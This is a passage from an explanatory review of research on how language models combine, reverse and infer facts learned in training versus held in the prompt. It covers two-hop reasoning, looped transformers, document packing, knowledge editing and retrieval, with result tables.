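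This account would also explain the results that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. When both facts were invented, the model had never used the second one as the second step of an inference. When the second fact was about Scala, the model had probably seen plenty of pretraining text that required it to recall something about Scala without seeing the name immediately beforehand. If so, the model should fail when a natural fact leads to an invented one. Balesni and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, so their conclusion that one natural fact is enough goes further than their evidence. The gap that Yang and colleagues found between countries and years may have a similar cause. Text often requires a reader to work out which country someone comes from and then recall its capital or language, but much less often requires a reader to work out a year and then recall something about it.

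The account also explains why forcing the birthplaces into higher layers didn't help. The model still learned them from sentences that contained Hay's name, so those layers never had to start from a bridge entity that the model had inferred.

### Using the same layers twice

If the upper layers haven't been trained to do what the lower layers do, one remedy is to use the same layers for both steps. Zhang and colleagues built a looped transformer, which passes the text through the same four layers twice. Whatever the model learns about Hay is then available on both passes. The second pass can use it only if the vector for Hay at the end of the first pass resembles the one the model uses when it reads her name. Looped training raised the similarity between these vectors from 0.35 in the standard model to 0.68 in the looped one, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

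The last column of the table shows the effect. The effect was smaller but still large on questions in ordinary English about real facts from Wikidata, a public database. The looped model answered 79% of these questions correctly when only the second fact had not been used in a two-hop question during training, and 66% when neither fact had.

Zhang and Chen got a much worse result from a plain looped model. They invented two worlds of 500 entities each and trained models on all 10,000 single facts, but on two-hop sentences from only one world. When asked two-hop questions about the other world, a standard eight-layer transformer, a plain looped model and an existing variant of the looped design each answered at most 1.2% correctly.

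The two results probably differ because the training data had different ratios of two-hop facts to individual facts. Zhang and colleagues used about seven two-hop facts for each individual fact that appeared in them, while Zhang and Chen used two, or four in a further test. Zhang and Chen note that other researchers have also succeeded with plain looped models only at high ratios. The ratio in ordinary text isn't known.

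### Training on answers and training on every token

Zhang and Chen were mainly interested in a different weakness of the earlier work. Wang and colleagues, like others who ran controlled studies, trained their models to predict only the last word of each sentence, the answer, whereas real language models train on every token. In "Russ's spouse's birthplace is Showing", answer-only training scores only the prediction of "Showing". Next-token training also scores the prediction of "birthplace" after "Russ's spouse's", although the sentence could just as well have continued with "employer" or "age".

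To see what difference this makes, they first needed a model that could do the task, so they designed a family of looped models called Baton. After the first loop, a Baton model converts its best guess at the bridge entity into the vector it uses when that entity's name appears in the text, then passes this vector to the second loop. This works like a one-word chain of thought that doesn't appear in the output.

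The form was essential. In one test, Zhang and Chen passed on the model's internal vector without converting it. The model had the right bridge entity in at least 99.9% of the questions about the other world, but answered at most about 3% of them correctly. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can find the bridge entity and still be unable to use it.

The most successful version under both kinds of training, Baton-Q₀, gave these results on questions about the other world, averaged over six runs:

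| Training | Highest accuracy reached | Accuracy at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On answers only | 99% | 99% |
| On every token | 78% | 49% |

When trained on every token, the model learned to combine facts and then partly lost the ability. Final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86%, but every run finished below every answer-only run. The models still recalled the single facts perfectly and usually found the right bridge entity. When Zhang and Chen supplied the correct bridge entity, final accuracy rose by at most 18 percentage points, so the decline was in the second step.

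A simpler version, Baton-H, shows more directly how next-token training can get in the way. Accuracy reached 100% when the model was trained on answers only, and 0% when it was trained on every token. The model has to work out the bridge entity just after "Russ's spouse's", but next-token training also trains it to predict "birthplace" at that point, so the two tasks compete. When Zhang and Chen removed only that target from training, peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%. It later fell to 6%, so this conflict wasn't the only problem.

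Zhang and Chen narrowed down the cause of the later decline but could not explain it. One possible cause was the chance selection of training sentences. The training set contains only some of the possible two-hop sentences, and a model lowers its loss by memorizing which ones were included. Zhang and Chen removed this incentive by replacing the unpredictable targets with ideal probabilities, but accuracy still declined. When they also removed every target except the answer from the two-hop sentences, accuracy stayed between 99% and 100%. So in this setting, learning to predict the other words in two-hop sentences damaged the model's ability to combine facts.

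The experiment used very small models and a single sentence pattern, which the Baton design depends on, so it can't show that the same thing happens in a commercial language model. It does show that success under answer-only training poorly predicts what next-token training will produce, which casts some doubt on the more optimistic results from models trained on answers alone.

### Putting related documents together

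Placing related documents next to each other in training might help, since models combine facts more easily when they appear in the same document. Developers already join documents into longer sequences, a practice called packing, mainly to save computing time. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested how packing affects performance on multi-hop questions.

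They took three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on the Wikipedia articles behind two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They packed together articles that the datasets list under the same question, including some that are related to it but useless for answering it. They reshuffled the groups on every pass through the data. The models then learned to answer questions by writing out the articles they needed from memory, followed by the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, the results were:

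| Articles per training sequence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 67.5% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 77.3% |

Packing a few articles into each sequence helped all three models, but packing too many reduced the gain. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2 2B did slightly worse with ten articles per sequence than with one. With ten, it also got the content wrong for 47% of the articles it recalled by the right title, compared with 11% with two. The gains disappeared when Prato and colleagues prevented the model from attending to other articles in the same sequence, so the benefit doesn't come merely from processing more text at once.

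We can learn little from these results about whether a model can combine facts without writing them out. Prato and colleagues call the task latent because the facts are in the weights, but their models write out each article before answering, which is a form of chain of thought. Part of the improvement was in choosing and recalling the right articles, which a model has to do before it can combine anything. The packing also relied on lists of which articles belong to the same question. A developer packing billions of web pages would have to guess which facts someone might later want to combine. Packing also took more training. Gemma needed to process 1.6 million articles with no packing and 2.8 million with four per sequence before its loss stopped falling.

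### Longer chains in larger models

The controlled experiments used small models or brief fine-tuning, so large pretrained models might not have the same difficulty. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImplicitHop*, using chains of one to six facts from Wikidata. A typical two-hop question is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They turned off the models' written reasoning and used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it.

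Large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory. With the facts in the prompt, all three scored 100%, even though the prompt gave every entity an invented name and included 16 irrelevant chains. Their accuracy from memory never exceeded 12% on chains of four or more facts, and was between 2% and 6% on chains of six.

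The two-hop scores of 37% to 64% are much higher than both the chance-level results with invented facts and GPT-4o's 7.6%. The tests aren't directly comparable, because they use different relations and filters. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. This excludes some shortcuts, but two entities can appear together on many web pages without a link in Wikidata. Some of the correct answers may therefore come from association rather than from combining two facts.

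The results on longer chains are harder to explain by association, and accuracy falls faster than it would if the error rate per step were constant. The best of the three models answered 64% of two-hop questions correctly. If each additional step had that same chance of success, a model would get 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 26%, of the four-fact chains right. None of the three reached half of that. Each extra step seems to be harder than the one before, as one would expect if every step uses up some of the model's limited number of layers.

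## Which other simple inferences fail, and which succeed?

Models also fail at some inferences that need only one fact and no reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then asked them whether one of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born in an even month. The models could give her birth date, October 2, 1996, so they only had to recognise October as the tenth month. They still needed thousands of practice questions about other people before they did much better than guessing.

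### Working with a remembered fact

Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on others. Some questions were about one person's birth month, and others were about which of two people was born in a later month. The researchers also gave each of 100 fields of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score, as a stand-in for a real ranking, and asked whose field was luckier. In one version of the fine-tuning, half of the answers came after a hint that stated the relevant facts, such as "October", which amounts to a very short chain of thought. The table shows the models' accuracy on the test questions.

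| Question | People in practice questions | Guessing | No hints in training or test | Hints in training only | Hints in training and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Luckier field? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
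| How much luckier? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The models eventually learned to sort months into odd and even, though a few dozen examples should have been enough for only twelve months. They barely learned to rank fields of study, and they still did little better than chance in a larger experiment with 2.5 million training examples.

With hints, almost all the remaining errors came from recall. After practice on 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct birth month 91.0% of the time. If it answered correctly whenever it had the right month and guessed on the other 9%, it would score 95.5%, close to the 94.2% it achieved. But training with hints did little for a model that later had to answer without them. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that first giving the model extra practice at answering direct questions about birth dates and fields of study made almost no difference.

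Some of their other results look more like the reversal curse. A model that could give a whole birth date often couldn't give only the year. The biographies used the American format, with the year last, so the model had always predicted the year after the month and day. Similarly, when every biography named the employer before the employer's city, the model could answer in that order but did much worse if it had to give the city first. Shuffling the sentences in the biographies fixed this.

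However, word order can't explain the trouble with even months, because the month comes first in the date. The problem is more like a two-hop question, with October as the bridge entity.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on about 5,000 people with Wikipedia biographies and found a similar weakness. GPT-4 could give their birth dates 99% of the time. When it had to say immediately which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that GPT-4 had seen fewer relevant examples for the shorter period. Another possible reason is that birth dates within a decade are closer together.

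### Comparing by position on a scale

Shaki and colleagues found this effect of distance in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They added ten new symbols to the models' vocabularies and trained the models on questions about which symbols were smaller than which, adjusting only the vectors that represent the new symbols. In one version, the models learned that each symbol is smaller than the next and that later symbols are not smaller than earlier ones. The models then had to compare symbols further apart.

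Llama was right 61% of the time for symbols two places apart and 90% of the time for symbols nine places apart. Mistral's accuracy rose from 56% to 94%. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the models learned a rough position for each symbol, so small errors mattered less when the symbols were far apart. Distant pairs should have been harder if the models had worked through the order one link at a time. In Llama, the new vectors were arranged much like the vectors for ordinary numbers. People also compare distant numbers faster and more accurately than close ones.

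Language models can sometimes compare facts stored in their weights. Boshi Wang and colleagues found that small transformers couldn't chain together facts they had seen only in isolation. Similar models could learn to compare such facts, though, if training continued long enough.

### Consequences of a changed fact

A model should also revise related answers when one of its facts changes. If it learns that someone has a new spouse, it should give a different answer about that person's mother-in-law. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether models make such revisions, using several thousand facts from Wikidata. They changed the facts by knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to replace or add a particular fact without training the model on ordinary text.

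One of their examples gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. It follows that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and that Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded it. Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked when they asked about the edited fact itself, and only test questions for which the model had already known the necessary facts. For GPT-2, the three editing methods gave these results:

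| What the question requires | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A logical consequence, such as a symmetric relation | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The edited fact followed by another fact | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Another fact followed by the edited fact | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| A fact the edit should not have changed | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that editing methods make local changes that don't spread to related facts. But in the last row, the model got more than 60% of the questions wrong after the edits, although it had answered all of them correctly before and should have continued to do so. The edits therefore also damaged much of what the model knew about the person, and a wrong answer about a consequence may result from this damage rather than from a missing inference.

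A sample of 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME supports the same conclusion. The models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases, and in the rest they declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. A model that had simply failed to draw the inference would more often have kept its old answer.

*ChainEdit* (2025), which proposes a method for spreading edits to related facts, calls logical consequences the most challenging kind. The results for ROME and MEMIT fit that, but MEND did better on logical consequences than on either kind of chained question. Accuracy also depends heavily on which fact is edited. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for facts about randomly chosen entities and 5.5% for facts about popular ones. A popular entity has more facts connected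 to it, so a single edit conflicts with more of what the model has already learned.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the change into the prompt, with wording such as "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. This gave the best average results, but GPT-3 still got only 31% to 69% of the questions about logical consequences right, depending on the set of facts. In a sample of 100 such questions, it declined to answer almost half.

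### Contraposition and negation

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether language models can apply contraposition to rules they learned in training. One could train a model on invented rules such as "if a stone is velmite, it is magnetic", and then ask whether a stone that isn't magnetic can be velmite. The correct answer is no. The pair of statements that Berglund and colleagues propose for future work wouldn't test this, because the second statement doesn't follow from the first.

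Contraposition may be hard for language models because it requires reversing the order of a rule's terms and also negating both. A yes-or-no question would make it easier, because the prompt would then contain both terms.

The closest available evidence comes from Shaki and colleagues' experiments with ordered symbols. If a is smaller than b, then b is not smaller than a, so a model that has learned the first statement should reject the reverse. After training only on true statements about neighbouring symbols, Llama correctly rejected the reversed statements 1% of the time and Mistral 3%. This was partly because the training set contained no false statements, so the models mostly learned to accept whatever they were asked about. Llama's 97% to 99% accuracy on longer comparisons in this version isn't evidence of reasoning, because those comparisons were all true too.

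Shaki and colleagues then added examples of the order's other properties. Llama now rejected 12% of the false statements about neighbouring symbols but 97% of those about the two symbols at opposite ends of the order. The logical rule applies equally at every distance, so a model that had learned it should have done about equally well on both. Llama seems to have relied on the rough positions of the symbols here too.

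The same experiments tested symmetry with statements that one symbol equals another. After training only on a minimal set of statements, Llama judged the reversed equalities correctly 75% of the time and Mistral 65%, where chance was 50%. Shaki and colleagues take this as evidence that small models can avoid the reversal curse. But their method makes symmetry unusually easy to learn. Training adjusted only the symbols' vectors, and the vectors of equal symbols ended up close together, which is itself a symmetric relation. The models also only had to judge statements that contained both symbols, which is easier than producing a missing name.

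Other work on negation puts the premises in the prompt. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tests models on arguments whose premises either agree with or contradict what they know. The contradiction made little difference to accuracy on simple affirmative forms, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", but lowered it by more than 30 percentage points on two forms that involve negation. One of these, destructive dilemma, goes from "if P then Q", "if R then S" and "not Q or not S" to "not P or not R", which amounts to applying contraposition to two rules at once. If models handle negation this unreliably when they can read the premises, they are unlikely to do better when they have to recall them.

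There is slightly more evidence about rules that involve classes. Lampinen and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on the premises of syllogisms reached the correct conclusions somewhat more often than chance, although association between the terms may account for some of these successes. None of these studies isolates what a model learns from a sentence that denies a claim. Shaki and colleagues included some denials in their training data but didn't measure the effect of those sentences separately.

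### Working out what no document states

Models have also succeeded at inferences that seem much harder than judging whether October is an even month. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and places given code names such as "City 50337". One training example gave City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The model inferred that City 50337 was Paris, although no document said so and none gave its distance from a city less than 2,000 km away.

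There were five hidden cities, with 5,045 training examples for each. After training, the researchers asked which city each name stood for, and the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any steps. The models could also use the conclusion to answer further questions. When asked to choose a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. To answer this question, a model must work out which country the city is in and then recall something about that country.

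Treutlein and colleagues argue that the models identified the cities during training, not by recalling distances when questioned. One reason is that GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the distances in its prompt and asked it to answer without writing out its reasoning. If the model couldn't identify the city from distances in its prompt, it's hard to see how it could do so from distances it had to recall first.

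In another task, GPT-3.5 learned individual input-output pairs from 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. For example, one function divided by three and rounded down, so an input of 19 gave 6. The model could then write a correct definition for most of the simple functions. It could also give the input for a stated output, although in training it had only predicted outputs from inputs.

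Treutlein and colleagues give two reasons why this may not be an exception to the reversal curse. The functions are simple rules, unlike the arbitrary link between an invented person and an invented film. The model also learned how to invert simple functions in pretraining, so once it has learned that a function adds 14, it can subtract 14 from the output without recalling any training examples in reverse. It would have no comparable way to work out Daphne Barrington's name from the title of her film.

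Harder versions of these tasks show how unreliable the ability is. When GPT-3.5 had to apply one learned function to the output of another, it did only 6% better than a baseline, even with some practice on other functions. In another task, the training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. The model identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. A name such as "City 50337" probably helps by giving the model something to attach its conclusion to.

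The researchers also trained models on the results of coin flips, where some coins landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Telling the two kinds of coin apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the right probability, but those trained on the 80% coins consistently assigned a higher probability to the answer "80%" than those trained on the 70% coins did. From this difference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

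### True and accidental connections

A model can also combine a new fact about a person with facts it learned in pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, give the example of a model that is fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and can then answer "Japanese" when asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. They attribute this to two kinds of components in the network. Some store the new fact as a change in their weights. Others, which formed during pretraining, query that fact and process the result into an answer. In this two-hop question, the first fact is new and the second comes from pretraining, a combination that also worked for Balesni and colleagues.

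Huang and colleagues tested whether models infer one fact from another when the two are connected only by accident. They fine-tuned five models on text about invented people in five groups. Everyone in a group had the same two attributes, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The text gave the first attribute for everyone but the second for only 20% of the people, leaving the models to infer it for the rest. In one version, the cities had their real languages. In the others, the pairings were arbitrary, so everyone in Paris might speak Japanese, or everyone in one country might use the programming language Java.

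A model's score is the position of the right answer, counting from zero, when ten possible answers are ranked by the probability the model gave them, highest first. The table gives average scores, and lower is better.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
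| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models learned the real languages almost perfectly from as few as four people per group. They also learned many of the arbitrary pairings, but less reliably. Five of the ten possible answers were of the wrong kind, such as cities when the question asked for a language, so a model that just ruled those out and guessed among the rest would average 2. Half of the twenty results for arbitrary pairings are below 1, which is clearly better than that, but several are close to 2 or worse. The experiment shows that models can extend an accidental connection to new people, but not that they do so as easily as with a true one.

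Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen using a transformer with a single layer. With its attention held fixed, the model scores each possible answer by adding two numbers from a matrix W:

score(answer) = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

Suppose the training text says that Raul lives in Paris but not which language he speaks. No training example has "French" after Raul's name, so nothing directly raises W(French, Raul). Its value depends on how the model stores the matrix.

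If training adjusts every entry of W independently, it tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. This solution gives Raul the same score for every language, so the model can't choose between them. But transformers store W as the product of two matrices, and training then favours a solution with a small nuclear norm, which is lower when the columns of a matrix share a few common patterns. The columns for other people in Paris already have a pattern that raises both "Paris" and "French". Reusing that pattern for Raul increases the nuclear norm less than adding a separate one that raises only "Paris".

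Huang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the score of the correct language for someone like Raul exceeds that of any wrong answer by at least

min(√(m₁/m₂), 1)

where m₁ is the number of people in each group whose language appears in training and m₂ is the number whose language doesn't. On the same scale, the gap for answers that do appear in training is at least 1. With one person in five in the first category, m₁/m₂ is 1/4 and the guaranteed gap is 0.5. The formula doesn't depend on whether the connection is true. In a test with 80 people, both ways of storing W fitted the training data perfectly, but only the product version gave the right answers for the untrained cases.

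The same mechanism couldn't recover Barrington's name from her film. The inference about Raul reuses a pattern that training has already built for other people in Paris. Nobody else in the training data directed *A Journey Through Time*, so there's no pattern to reuse.

### Conditions for success

Direction explains part of the difference between these successes and failures. In the experiments with hidden cities and with people like Raul, the invented name came before the answer in both training and testing. Reversal swaps this order, and a question about only the year of a birth date leaves out words that came before the year in training. Direction explains less well why the models of Treutlein and colleagues could also say, to some extent, which meaningless name belonged to a given function. That seems to require going from a description to a name, although offering a choice of names makes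 this much easier.

Examples of the rule also help, but they don't always work. Four people per group were enough in Huang and colleagues' experiments, whereas after thousands of practice questions Allen-Zhu and Li's models still couldn't reliably tell whether a birth month was even-numbered. The kind of rule may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues paired each city with one language, so the model only had to replace one label with another. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also did well at this kind of task, such as giving a birth month as a number, but struggled to group several months under one answer or compare two people. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of experiments used different models and training methods.

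The inferences also differ in whether they help with the training task. A model that represents City 50337 as Paris can predict thousands of distances in its training data more accurately, so next-token training favours that representation even though no document identifies the city. Learning to recall a director's name from a film doesn't improve any prediction if the name always comes before the film.

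How a model has stored a fact may also matter. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further conclusions in a given task, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. In one example, a model learns to answer "crab" for Paris and is tested on whether it extends this to Munich using what it already knows about the two cities. The best predictor of success was whether a simple linear formula could read the relevant facts from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning. This predicted generalization better than recall did, even after the analysis controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject occurred. This would help explain why extra practice at recalling birth dates did so little for Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Feng and colleagues similarly report that a model can learn a new fact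 in its early or late layers, and that the location affects which further conclusions it can draw.

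## Why does the same model succeed when the facts are in its prompt?

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about Daphne Barrington, then asked it who directed *A Journey Through Time*. It never named her. To test whether this was because the model couldn't understand such a question or make such an inference, they put the facts in the prompt instead.

### The prompt test

Each prompt began with three solved examples of the task, followed by one fact and a question that required the model to give that fact in the other order. When the fact put the name first, the model read that Barrington directed the film, then read a question asking who its director was, and then had to complete "The person you are asking for is". GPT-3 models of all four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% (one error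 in 30 facts) when it had to produce the description.

So the models could interpret the question and write an unfamiliar name as the answer. But the test was easy, because the last statement in the prompt contained one name and one description, and the question repeated one of them. A model could succeed by copying the other, a pattern the solved examples demonstrated.

Lampinen and colleagues made copying much harder by putting the entire celebrity dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so that the model had to find the one relevant person among dozens. It still chose the right name over three wrong ones almost every time, but it almost never did so after fine-tuning on the same sentences. With neither the dataset in its prompt nor the fine-tuning, it scored near chance, so the names themselves did not reveal the answers.

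### How attention can read a fact backwards

A transformer moves information between tokens by attention. In each layer, the model compares a token's vector with those of earlier tokens and copies information from the ones that match best. Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2025), a later paper in the series that includes the biography experiments, gives a simple example of how this retrieves a fact. Suppose the prompt says "Barrington directed *Journey*" and mentions Barrington again later, and treat each name as a single token. Attention only looks backwards, so the vector for the first "Barrington" can't include anything about the film. The retrieval therefore takes two steps:

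1. In an early layer, the vector for "Journey" takes in information about Barrington, who came before it. It now encodes both the film and the director.
2. In a later layer, the second "Barrington" matches the director part of that vector and retrieves the film.

Allen-Zhu describes only this forward case, but the same vector can also help answer the reverse question because it holds both terms. If the question mentions *Journey*, its token matches the film part of the vector and can retrieve the director. This is a simplified picture, and neither Berglund and colleagues nor Lampinen and colleagues traced these steps in the models they tested.

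There is good evidence that attention helps models retrieve facts from their prompts. Allen-Zhu trained transformers and several "linear" models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size, and gave each model the birth years of five people in its prompt. When asked for one of the years, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text mixed in, the transformers scored at least 99.5%, but the linear models fell to between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3%, while the largest transformers stayed above 97%.

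Attention can't help in the same way when the fact is only in the weights. The prompt then mentions the film but not Barrington, so no earlier vector holds both. Her name has to come from whatever the film's title triggers in the weights. Berglund and colleagues cite research by Geva and others, who argue that transformers store facts as directed pairs of a key and a value. The key is a cue in the text, and the value is the information the model retrieves when the cue appears. If training has stored the film as a value under the key "Barrington", her name retrieves the film, but the film's title retrieves nothing about her unless training has also stored a pair in the other direction.

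Next-token training also gives models plenty of practice at reversing facts within a document. When an article about Tereshkova states the same fact in both orders, a model can use the first statement to predict the second, so training reinforces this.

These models can therefore reverse a fact, at least when it is in the prompt. We can't tell from this whether they have a general rule that identity is symmetric, which they fail to apply to stored facts, or can only look things up in text. If the account above is right, lookup is enough to explain their success, since a model can find the sentence about the film and return its director without any concept of identity.

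### Other inferences from the same facts

Lampinen and colleagues also compared putting facts in the prompt with fine-tuning on them, using three datasets about nonsense words. The first had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening phrases. The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The second had 69 syllogisms. For example, the model was given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to pick "All troff are yomp" out of six possible statements about troff and yomp. The third was the hierarchy of 110 invented categories in which fine-tuning alone had produced some reversals.

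Gemini generally did better when the facts were in its prompt than when it had been trained on them, but the size of the advantage varied widely. The advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons than on the celebrities, perhaps because the words were unfamiliar. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the facts in the prompt dropped significantly on that test too.

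On syllogisms, putting the premises in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning on them, although fine-tuning did beat chance. A model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because the words are associated. The conclusion happens to be valid here, but the same association would mislead the model if the premises used "some" instead of "all".

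The hardest questions in the hierarchy were about categories for which the data stated only the larger category they belonged to. The model had to work out everything else from that, and having the data in the prompt hardly helped. The test was also demanding because Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt for their largest datasets, since very long prompts confuse models. On some of the hierarchy tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini, Flash-8B, did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

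Another experiment used an invented procedure, loosely modelled on differentiation, which turns b^x into x^b and has similar rules for other expressions. With only a few worked examples, Gemini generally applied the procedure better when the examples were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples steadily improved the results of fine-tuning but made little difference in the prompt. So the prompt's advantage may shrink as training data grows, at least for procedures.

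### Training on the model's own inferences

A model that can draw an inference from its prompt can write the inference down, and its developers can then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In one, they showed a language model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and consequences, giving it worked examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the other, they put the whole training set into the prompt and asked what followed from one document given the rest. They then added the generated text to the fine-tuning data.

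This largely closed the gap. On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model did about as well as it had with the dataset in its prompt. It did better than that on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy tests, though questions about the categories with only one known fact remained hard. Lampinen and colleagues note that fine-tuning may have made the nonsense words more familiar, which would give the fine-tuned model an advantage unrelated to inference.

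The generated text worked best when every sentence was a separate training example. If "gruds are a type of abmes" and "abmes include gruds" appear in the same document, the model can predict much of the second sentence from the first, so training does less to store the reversed fact in its weights. This probably also explains why repeating the name throughout each biography didn't help Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

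This method does not make the fine-tuned model any better at reversing a fact on its own. A model reversed the original sentence earlier, with that sentence in its prompt, so the question now follows the order of a training sentence, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's rewritten biographies. The method works, but someone has to decide before training which kinds of consequences to generate.

### Putting the original text back into the prompt

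The alternative is to keep the training documents and look them up when a question arrives. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that this provides something that learning in the weights lacks. The title comes from experiments on rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water, which showed that they had learned where it was before they had any use for it.

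Lampinen and colleagues claim that language models mostly fail to do this. Suppose a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle" and on the question of whom Plato taught. They predict the following results:

| Question | "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the prompt | It is only in the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who did Plato teach? | correct | correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | correct | usually wrong |

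Suppose a model has learned that Plato taught Aristotle and can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" is in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues argue that it will still fail without the sentence, even if it would predict that question when reading the sentence. Predicting a question doesn't train the model to answer it later without the sentence.

To test this, researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 20,000 relations among 1,000 invented entities, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". For all but 200 of the relations, they also trained it on the reverse, such as "fep are meeker than dax". An eighth of the training examples gave both directions together. The model learned those 200 relations in the forward direction and could reverse relations given in its prompt, but it scored close to zero when it had to produce the missing reversals from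 memory.

The model saw 99% of the relations in both directions but didn't extend the pattern to the other 1%. This is much stronger evidence than the celebrity experiment could give, because that experiment included only a small set of examples in both orders.

A second experiment produced a similar failure without any change of order. Lampinen and colleagues invented 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The training data included the codebooks themselves and messages encoded with them, but some entries in some codebooks never occurred in a message. The model could recite those entries and could use them when the codebook was in its prompt. Without the codebook, it almost always failed to encode messages made up of those entries' input symbols, so training it to recite an entry hadn't taught it to use that entry.

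They then trained and tested a version of the model with relevant documents added to its prompt. For the missing reversals, the prompt included the forward statement along with some irrelevant ones. This version did very well on both the reversals and the codebooks. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, and neither did training on larger batches, so the improvement came from the relevant text.

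Retrieval helped less on harder tasks. In a maze modelled on the rat experiments, artificial agents had to find objects they had often passed but never had to find before. They succeeded more often when they could retrieve records of earlier journeys through the maze, but they were still far from perfect.

The main limitation is that the researchers chose the relevant documents themselves, so the model never had to find them. A search for *A Journey Through Time* would easily find the sentence about Barrington, because it contains the film's title. Finding the right documents for a question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" would be harder, because the document that names Stevie Wonder's mother may not mention the song. Still, with retrieval, nobody has to guess in advance which inferences will be needed, and Lampinen and colleagues expect the two methods to complement each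 other.

### Learning to use the prompt

Having the right text in the prompt isn't enough if the model hasn't learned to use it. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that gave a relation in both directions, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right, and about 6% on the codebooks. The relevant documents were in its prompt during both training and testing, but it had seen too few examples of how one part of a text can answer a question about another.

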